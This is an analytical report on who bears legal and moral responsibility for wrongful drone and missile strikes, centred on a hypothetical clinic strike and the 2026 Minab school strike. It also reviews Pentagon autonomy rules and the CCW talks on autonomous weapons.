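On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if legislation did not come in time.

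The plans and the nearly $55 billion that the Pentagon wants to spend on drones and autonomy in the 2027 fiscal year, under an existing office, are good evidence that American leaders are committed to drones. They don't show that the United States has decided to let drones attack without supervision. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with cheap ones. A remotely piloted drone fits that description as well as one that picks its own targets. CSIS noticed the same ambiguity in Ukraine, where officials often say "autonomous" when they mean "unmanned".

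Still, a headquarters that aims to field cheap drones in very large numbers will face the attention problem first. The memo also calls for the services to receive instructions on robotics career fields by 4 December. If the services train operators more slowly than factories deliver drones, each operator will have more drones to watch, regardless of the rule on human control.

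## Who is responsible when such a strike is wrong?

After a mistaken strike, "responsible" can mean that a state owes compensation, that a soldier is guilty of a crime, or that somebody deserves blame whether or not a court can punish them. Who is responsible for a strike can depend on which meaning is used. A satellite-linked drone also involves people who had no part in most earlier bombing, such as satellite engineers who can cut a connection in mid-flight.

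### Six contributors to one mistake

In an invented example, an army moves out of an ammunition depot at the edge of a town, and the town later opens a clinic in the building. Four years later, the enemy's database still lists the building as a depot. The enemy's targeting software detects vans arriving every morning, treats them as a sign of military activity and moves the site up its list of targets. An analyst looks at one image for 40 seconds and confirms the target. The commander, who has 30 other proposals to deal with that hour, approves an attack by a one-way drone with a camera and a satellite link.

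Ninety seconds before impact, the drone's operator sees people queueing at the door and asks the commander for permission to turn the drone away. The commander takes 20 seconds to agree. By then the drone has lost its link, because the satellite provider has just begun disconnecting terminals that move faster than 160 km/h. The army has set its drones to continue an attack when they lose contact, so the strike goes ahead and kills 19 people.

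| Contributor | What they knew | What they controlled | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data maintainer | The entry was four years old | The entry and its date | The error at its source, with one recent image |
| Software firm | The program doesn't check the age of an entry | The program's design and the warnings that come with it | Nothing on the day, but a warning added earlier might have alerted the analyst |
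| Analyst | A label and one image | Whether to confirm the target | The proposal, by asking for a second image |
| Commander | The analyst had confirmed the target | The approval, the pace of work and the drone's settings | The attack, until the link failed |
| Satellite provider | Customers fly drones with its terminals | The connection | Not the attack, but the loss of contact |
| Drone operator | People were standing at the door | The drone's course, for about 20 seconds | The attack, by turning first and asking afterwards |

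The maintainer had years to correct the entry, but how much blame he deserves depends on his workload. If ten people look after 100,000 entries and need 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all once takes each person 2,500 hours, well over a year's work. In that case, whoever decided that ten people were enough is mostly at fault.

The software firm's responsibility depends largely on what it told the army. If the firm warned in the manual that the program ignores the age of the data, the army accepted that risk. If the firm's salespeople let officers believe that the program would catch outdated entries, the firm shares the blame for the officers' trust in the program.

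The satellite provider's engineers had never heard of the clinic. But if they knew that customers flew armed drones with their terminals, they could foresee that a sudden cut-off would leave nobody able to call off some of the drones. Ukrainian units have already faced a speed limit of this kind. A day's notice would have let the army ground the drones or change their settings.

The operator could have changed course at once. If standing orders prohibited that, the orders were at fault. The commander had more control than anyone else. He approved the target and accepted 30 proposals an hour, and he or his superiors chose what the drone would do without a connection. If they had set it to abort, nobody would have died, even with the other mistakes.

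### What the state owes

A state can be held responsible for an unlawful strike even if nobody establishes whether the analyst or the commander made the decisive mistake. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches its obligations under international law. Whatever members of its armed forces do in war counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders.

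The state is also responsible for a company's conduct if it has given the company governmental functions or directs what the company does. It probably isn't responsible for a provider's decision to limit service against the army's wishes. But the state would rarely avoid responsibility for the strike this way, because its own officers chose the clinic as a target and its own forces chose the drone's settings.

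A state responsible for a wrongful strike owes full reparation, but it is hard to make it pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down. The two governments settled in 1996. Without admitting liability, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. Iran had relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty for jurisdiction. The United States has since ended that treaty, so a new case would be harder to bring.

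### What counts as enough checking

The most relevant duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty protecting civilians and other victims of war. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but the United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) stresses that the general duty of constant care applies to everyone involved in an attack, which would include the analyst and the data maintainer.

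"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A missile launcher about to fire may leave time for only one look. The depot could not move, so the army could have obtained a recent image before attacking it. By not doing so, the army very likely breached the duty to verify.

With a satellite link, the duty to cancel the strike lasts until impact, because people can still act on what they learn. Choosing whether a drone continues or aborts when it loses contact is also a choice of method of attack, so a commander should be able to justify it.

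An honest mistake is not necessarily a breach of the laws of war. Lawyers often cite Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his decision seemed justified on the information he had at the time. Databases make this principle harder to apply, because an army may hold a correction in a system that its commander doesn't use.

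### When a mistake becomes a crime

A criminal conviction requires much more than a missed precaution. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. This means knowing the relevant facts and either meaning to cause the result or knowing that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Nobody in the clinic case meets that test, because the analyst and the commander thought they were attacking a depot, and the operator tried to stop the attack once he saw the queue.

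If the analyst had instead warned that the site might be a clinic, and the commander had replied that he had no time to find out, the commander would have been reckless. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. ICC judges have generally read Article 30 as requiring something close to certainty, so recklessness is not enough. But in its 2003 judgement on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. The commander could therefore be convicted under the tribunal's standard even if the ICC would acquit him.

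Software that expresses its confidence as a number makes the test stranger still. A commander who approves 100 targets, each with a 90% chance of being military, can be almost certain that some of them are civilian. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 targets are military is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003, or about one in 38,000.

A commander who approves a list of targets may be nearly certain that some of them are unlawful, but he can still say that each one was probably lawful. Prosecutors usually have to prove a crime attack by attack, and no international court seems to have ruled on whether near-certainty about the whole list is enough to convict.

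Under Article 28, which covers command responsibility, a military commander is liable if he knew, or should have known, that forces under his effective control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than the knowledge Article 30 requires. But someone under his command must first have committed a crime. An analyst's carelessness is not a crime under the Rome Statute, and a program is not a subordinate, so the commander in the clinic case would probably escape liability under Article 28 as well.

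National military law can punish less serious faults. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) points to Article 92 of the US military code, which covers neglect of duty and doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit civilians. But the US military disciplined 16 people and put nobody on trial after an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The attack killed 42 staff and patients, according to *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a law paper that proposes legal responsibility for recklessness.

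### The school in Minab

The best-known wrongful strike of the Iran war was carried out with cruise missiles, not drones. On 28 February 2026, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab while children were in class. Bellingcat, an open-source research group, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and Iranian state media later showed fragments of one, as ProPublica reported. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, but President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike.

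Most accounts of the Pentagon's review give the number of missiles as two, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives three. Reported death tolls also differ. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Other reports put the toll between 165 and 175. The prosecutor works for a party to the war, but his list is the most specific.

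The target data was about ten years out of date. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible by 2017. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, and Central Command used coordinates from that database.

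An analyst had spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database, according to Bloomberg's September investigation, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The US military therefore had the correct information for about seven years. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also mentions a delayed move from one intelligence database to another.

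Most of the people whose job was to catch such errors were also gone. Under orders from Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its staff working to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, according to Erfan, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the strike.

### Did AI cause it?

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably due to human error, not new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. By the autumn, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished review listed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images among the causes.

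These accounts can be reconciled. The wrong label came from an old database entry, and there is no public evidence that image-recognition software mistook the school for a barracks. But staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and some at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do for the school. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* objects to treating "human error" as separate from the systems that shape how people process intelligence, and this fits what has since emerged. Erfan's headline goes too far in the other direction, since his own article lists AI as one of three failures.

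Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may well describe its contract accurately. But if officers believed the program would catch such deficiencies, someone at the Pentagon or the company should have corrected that belief before the war.

### An unfinished inquiry

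The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A general from outside Central Command took over the investigation. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports.

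Congress has tried to force the release of the report. In June, senators threatened in a draft bill to block three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the "complete and unredacted investigation" in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months.

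As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still listing questions for lawmakers to ask about AI targeting. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this body of law cannot give the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. That is true, but the nine-month delay here comes from the Pentagon, not the law.

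### Was Minab a war crime?

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack that hit a school. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, which Central Command denies carrying out. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

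The mission found that US forces recklessly targeted the school building, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", but did not find that anyone knowingly attacked a school. Anzalone's statement in *UN Report* (2026) that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building" is therefore easy to misread. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that, in the mission's view, the Americans had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did too little to verify it.

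Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a crime. Boothby thinks the attack appears to have breached the ban on attacking civilians and civilian objects, but was a war crime only if someone directed it at them with the required knowledge. *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, a JusticeInfo article, also sees a violation but no war crime, and criticises Iran for putting a school beside a base. Iran had a duty to keep civilians away from military sites where feasible, but its failure to do so would not release the attacker from its duty to check the target.

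Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that recklessness may be enough for a war crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further. It accepts that a missed precaution is not itself a war crime, but considers this failure so obvious that the targeting staff can hardly deny accepting the risk.

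The evidence of a breach of precautions is strong, because the target was fixed and years of satellite images showed a school. The criminal case is much weaker on what is publicly known, because prosecutors would have to show what a particular person knew. The analyst who noted the changes to the building in 2019 did not order the strike, and whoever approved it in 2026 may never have seen his note. A court can't combine one person's knowledge with another's decision to convict either of them. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

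The unpublished report could change this. CNN's sources said that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings about old intelligence. If the report identifies an officer who received a warning that covered the Minab site and approved the strike anyway, that officer could be accused of recklessness. The ICC could still hardly try the case. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court would need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or a referral from the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. An American court martial is more realistic, but the department withholding the report would have to start it.

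### Suing a state or a company

Families who can't get a prosecution may try to sue for damages, but they face even more obstacles. A state is generally immune in another country's courts for what its armed forces do in war, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in a 2012 case between Germany and Italy. American law lets people sue the US government for negligence, but not for combat activities in wartime or for injuries that occur abroad.

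In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of some of those killed on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes' Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It held that the combat exception protected the government, and that letting victims sue the manufacturers would undermine the policy behind that exception. If a software firm were sued today over a mistaken target, it would very likely cite this case first.

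The supplier would also have the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. The last condition gives a firm a reason to tell the army that its program ignores the age of the data. But software changes with every update, so it may be hard to show which version the government approved.

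Contractors can lose in court when their own employees do the harm. In 2024 an American jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison, to pay $42 million to three Iraqi former detainees who had sued in 2008. The company appealed. The case was about prisoner abuse rather than a faulty product, so it offers limited help to someone injured by a drone. A claim against a satellite provider would be even harder to win, because the plaintiff would have to show both that the provider owed strangers on the ground a duty to keep the connection working and that a working connection would have prevented the harm.

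### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think learning machines create a problem that better courts would not solve. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that we hold people responsible for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that neither its maker nor its user wrote or can predict. If so, it would be unjust to blame them for what it does, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

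Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. The programmers may have warned that the system could make such choices. The commander gave no such order, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its actions follow from his orders. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to answer for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

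One reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. An artillery officer can't predict where every shell will land, but he answers for firing near a village. Sparrow rejects this comparison because a shell doesn't choose its target. His objection is less persuasive for today's weapons. A commander who sends out a drone with an error rate of one in ten knows that rate, or should, even if he can't say which truck it will mistake for a launcher.

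Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare weapons to bridges. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be, and engineers are at fault if they build one below that standard. If a bridge that meets the standard collapses in an unforeseeable storm and kills people, no one is to blame. The same could be true of deaths caused by a well-tested weapon. The comparison leaves a moral difficulty, because the people under a drone, unlike drivers on a bridge, get nothing in return for the risk.

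Another reply is that the state can always be held responsible. In theory this provides for compensation, but it doesn't give Sparrow everything he wants, because a government can pay the families without any official having to explain his actions.

The responsibility gap is most plausible for a weapon that picks its own targets and does something no reasonable test would have revealed. The idea applies poorly to a linked drone that a person sends against an approved target. Everything that went wrong at the clinic was foreseeable, including the old entry, the hurried check and the setting that made the drone carry on. Minab also looks like a series of ordinary failures. In both cases many people had some responsibility, and the difficulty is dividing it among them.

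### Too many people to blame

When many people contribute to a decision, each can say they did only a small part and relied on the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. The maintainer is partly right to say that the analyst should have checked the image, as is the analyst who says that the commander decides, and the commander who says that the data was wrong.

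Each of the six contributors may deserve more than a small share of the blame. The analyst could have prevented all 19 deaths by asking for a second image, and that failure is no smaller because the commander could have prevented them too. Dividing the deaths by six gives about three each, which describes nobody's part in the attack. It makes more sense to ask whether each person neglected something that his job required and that he had the means to do.

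This also guards against the opposite mistake of blaming the last person in the chain. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for failures he had little control over. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, so she was partly to blame. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires them to intervene, and the company had designed her job that way.

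An officer who approves strikes is the "human in the loop" whom officials cite as proof of control, and his name is on the order. If he has 12 seconds per target, he can't check a ten-year-old database entry, and he may not see its date. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) questions whether an officer in this position can meet his legal obligations for the decision. He should be held responsible only for what he could have noticed or refused in the time he had. The rest should be the responsibility of the officers who set the pace and the officials who removed the people meant to check.

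Commanders who accept a pace they know to be unsafe can't use it as an excuse afterwards. A junior officer has less choice, since refusing to approve targets until he has more time could end his career. So an investigation that records only who pressed the button will tend to blame the wrong person. Investigators also need to establish what the officer saw on the screen, how long he had, and what he had been told about the software's errors.

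### Paying without proving guilt

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons. They would have to pay even if no individual was at fault. Her reason is that war crimes require wilful conduct, while an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation that nobody willed. Her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, extends the idea to civilian harm in general, including harm from lawful attacks. That version would cover Minab and the clinic, whether or not the weapon counted as autonomous.

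Space law offers a precedent in a 1972 convention that makes a state absolutely liable for damage on the ground caused by an object it launches into space. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981. The settlement came much faster than the one for Flight 655 and didn't require anyone to show who had made a mistake. But satellites fall rarely and by accident, while governments at war would be agreeing to pay for damage they expect to cause often.

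Strict liability could make checking targets worthwhile for an army that thinks mainly about costs. At the higher rate paid for Flight 655, $300,000 per person, compensation for the 156 deaths at Minab would be $46.8 million. If an analyst's time costs $200 an hour, spending an hour checking each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day would cost $200,000. But $46.8 million is about the price of 13 Tomahawks, and a government that can afford the war might just budget for the compensation.

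Reckless commanders should still face criminal law, because fixed payments alone could turn dead civilians into an operating expense. But families should be compensated even when no crime can be proved. The families in Minab would only have to show that an American missile hit the school, not what an analyst wrote in 2019 or what Maven failed to flag. However, a state that has paid may be under even less pressure to publish its investigation, so the same mistake could stay in the database.

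## What do the rules require, and what would protect human judgement?

Compensation comes after people have died, but other rules apply earlier, when an armed force designs a drone, tests it and decides how its staff will use it. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has set US rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. States have only just agreed to spend two years drafting an international text, which may or may not become binding.

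### What the American directive says

The Department of Defense's rewritten directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts weapons with a human on or out of the loop as autonomous and those with a human in the loop as semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but they may still find, track and rank possible targets, and steer their own final dive.

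Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. If Azov's Hornets belonged to the US military, a Hornet would be semi-autonomous when its operator picks the truck and autonomous when it attacks any truck matching a description, even though intelligence staff wrote the description. The Hornet can reportedly do both, and weapons with both modes are subject to the same approval rules as autonomous ones.

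The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that it had deliberately left "appropriate" undefined because the right level depends on the circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's defence against missiles and an attack on a building in a town. But the directive sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of drones per operator, so it is unclear whether an officer with 12 seconds per target meets the standard.

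It is more specific about design and training. Developers must test weapons realistically, against an enemy who adapts. The controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. The services must certify that operators have the training to use their judgement.

The American directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first review and its head of acquisition for the second. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, nor does it require a person in or on the loop, although press reports often say it does.

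Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. A LUCAS drone would be in this category if it only flies to coordinates chosen by a person. Weapons that defend bases, drones or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people. So are non-lethal means such as jamming.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow such a waiver to cover the legal review of the weapon. The 2023 version dropped that exception, although another paragraph still requires a legal review.

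### What a drone must do when it loses its link

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to make sure that, if the communications link failed or deteriorated, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft would not select and attack a target that no authorised operator had selected.

The 2023 version omits this sentence. The omission has a limited effect because a drone that picks a new target by itself is an autonomous weapon under the definitions, and such an attack drone needs senior approval. Senior officials could also approve exceptions under the 2012 version. But the old sentence required engineers to plan for one particular failure, and they now have to work this out from the definitions.

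Both versions also require, more generally, that a weapon end an attack or get further instructions from the operator if it can't complete the attack as its commander and operator intended. A drone without a link can't get instructions, so it would have to end the attack. The 2012 rule covered only the timing of the attack, and the 2023 version added the attack's area and other limits. The table applies the two versions to a semi-autonomous attack drone that loses contact.

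| What the drone does next | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Continues to the target an operator selected | Allowed if it can finish within the intended time | Allowed if it can keep to the intended time, area and other limits |
| Ends the attack | Required if it can't finish within the intended time | Required if it can't keep to those limits |
| Selects a new target by itself | Explicitly ruled out unless senior officials approve the design | Makes it an autonomous weapon, which needs senior approval |

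Neither version requires a drone to abort merely because it has lost contact. If a commander approved an attack on the condition that someone take a last look through the drone's camera, a drone that loses its link should break off. If he approved the attack with or without a link, the drone may carry on. An American commander could therefore probably have chosen the setting in the clinic example without breaching the directive, though the legal duty to take precautions would still have applied.

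### The 2026 update

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended by the end of September, so a new version may already have replaced the 2023 text.

During the review, Just Security asked the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a target group. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm to attack a formation of tanks that a surveillance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may search for them one by one. A tank moving at 40 km/h can travel 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search could cover more than 500 square kilometres and find tanks the operator never saw.

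The article, like Bondar and Mande, warns that rules about individual weapons may miss autonomy elsewhere in the network. The 2023 directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to Maven when Maven only proposes targets. For linked drones, the most useful changes would be restoring a sentence on lost communications and adding a rule for software that passes targets from a headquarters to a drone.

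### Two years to draft an "instrument"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do about lethal autonomous weapons after more than ten years of talks.

States agreed that a group of government experts will draft an international instrument on these weapons in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, a legal news service, states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The decision therefore leaves a treaty possible without mandating negotiations on one.

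*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. In the text at about two on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text read only that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

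Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the conference's result a failure, while the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, considered it a significant achievement. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni confirms that some countries objected to the word "negotiate". He still expects the drafting to settle which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates. That would mean discussing prohibitions and restrictions, but the states that had those words removed can also block the result of the drafting.

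About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98, and its headline says that they "support" a binding instrument. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one, so some may be less committed. Support for starting negotiations had grown. In September 2025, 42 countries jointly called the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

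The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's position at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep human control. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, but gave no figures.

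The American delegation told the same meeting that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. It proposed specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Before the November conference, the United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the agency's reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

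Austria, which wants a treaty, argued in September that technology leaves no time for another round of discussion, and that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The second argument is strong when applied to linked drones. Everybody agrees that attackers must take feasible precautions, but that duty doesn't specify what a drone should do when its link fails. One army can programme its drones to abort and another to carry on, and both can say that they comply. The American point about technical detail is also fair, since a rule on lost links would need a lot of it, but experts can work that out for a binding text as well as for a voluntary one.

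Treaty supporters could move the talks outside the CCW, for example to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. 163 states have backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. States concluded treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither. South Africa also wants a binding mandate, but it warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions. A treaty without the main military powers could still influence them through allies and public opinion, but it would not bind the forces that used LUCAS and Maven in Iran.

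### Would the draft cover targeting software?

The draft covers autonomous weapons but mostly not decision-support systems. The expert group's December 2025 working text, CCW GGE (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Maven doesn't fit this description as long as a person selects the target. But if Maven chose a launcher and sent the target's position to a LUCAS drone without anyone's approval, the software and the drone together would probably fit it.

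The group adopted a revised text by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of that week's session, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. A Hornet that can attack without an operator would then presumably count as autonomous even if its unit's policy leaves every decision to the operator. The same reasoning might cover a headquarters system with a human approval setting that a commander can switch off, although many states would surely dispute that.

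Even a binding treaty with this definition would probably not have applied to the Minab strike, which used cruise missiles aimed at coordinates.

The draft was once stricter about the weapons it does cover. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised a July version that set out specific measures for human judgement and control and required tests in realistic and varied conditions, as well as predictable and traceable functioning. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the absence of some of the practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. The United States, by contrast, called the passages on human judgement a critical advance.

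The ICRC had wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Its example of a target the second rule would exclude is a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

### More time and fresher data

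Armed forces can protect human judgement without waiting for either text. The simplest measure is to spend longer reviewing targets that aren't urgent. In Iran, planners knew of some 9,000 targets in advance. An extra half hour on each would have taken 4,500 hours, or about 118 hours a day over 38 days, which ten people on 12-hour shifts could have covered.

The main military drawback of a longer review is delay, and staff can avoid much of it by doing the review before the campaign starts. It is harder to stop commanders from calling every target urgent. A workable test of urgency is whether the target could move, fire or hide before the longer review ends. A missile launcher usually meets this test, while a building almost never does.

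A forced pause has reduced over-reliance among some users, but extra time helps only if reviewers have evidence to examine, which the volunteers in Holbrook's drone experiment did not have. Reviewers should therefore get at least one recent image or a second source during the extra half hour.

Rechecking old target data meets the same need. For example, software could block a target from being passed on until someone has compared its entry with an image from the past month. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours of work, which 25 analysts could finish in ten hours. The checks would compete with other work for satellites and analysts, and an army attacked without warning might have to skip some of them.

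Minab provides unusually direct evidence for this measure, because a recent satellite image would have shown the school. But a correction also has to reach the entry the targeting staff will use, as the analyst's unconnected 2019 note shows. Any approval based on the old entry should then lapse.

### A last look, and a default for when it fails

A satellite link gives the attacker a last chance to abort. To use it well, someone must be assigned to check the target at a set time before impact. Five minutes before impact, a drone flying at 185 km/h is about 15 kilometres from its target. Its own camera will seldom be much use at that distance, so the picture has to come from a surveillance drone or another sensor. The operator also needs permission to turn the drone away before asking the commander.

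The link adds about 70% to the price of a LUCAS drone, but a force could save money by reserving linked drones for places where civilians may appear. The benefit is hard to estimate without figures on how many attacks operators have called off. A link also doesn't guarantee that civilians will be spared, because somebody has to see them in time to call off the attack. Tomahawks have a link too, but it didn't save the school in Minab.

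A drone needs a default setting, either to continue or to abort, in case its link fails before the last look. Suppose links fail in 100 attacks, and civilians have arrived at two of the targets since approval. Drones that continue will hit all 100 targets, including those two, while drones that abort will spare the civilians but give up the other 98 strikes. With an abort setting, the enemy could also protect a site by jamming the link, as Ukrainian crews already do against drones that turn back.

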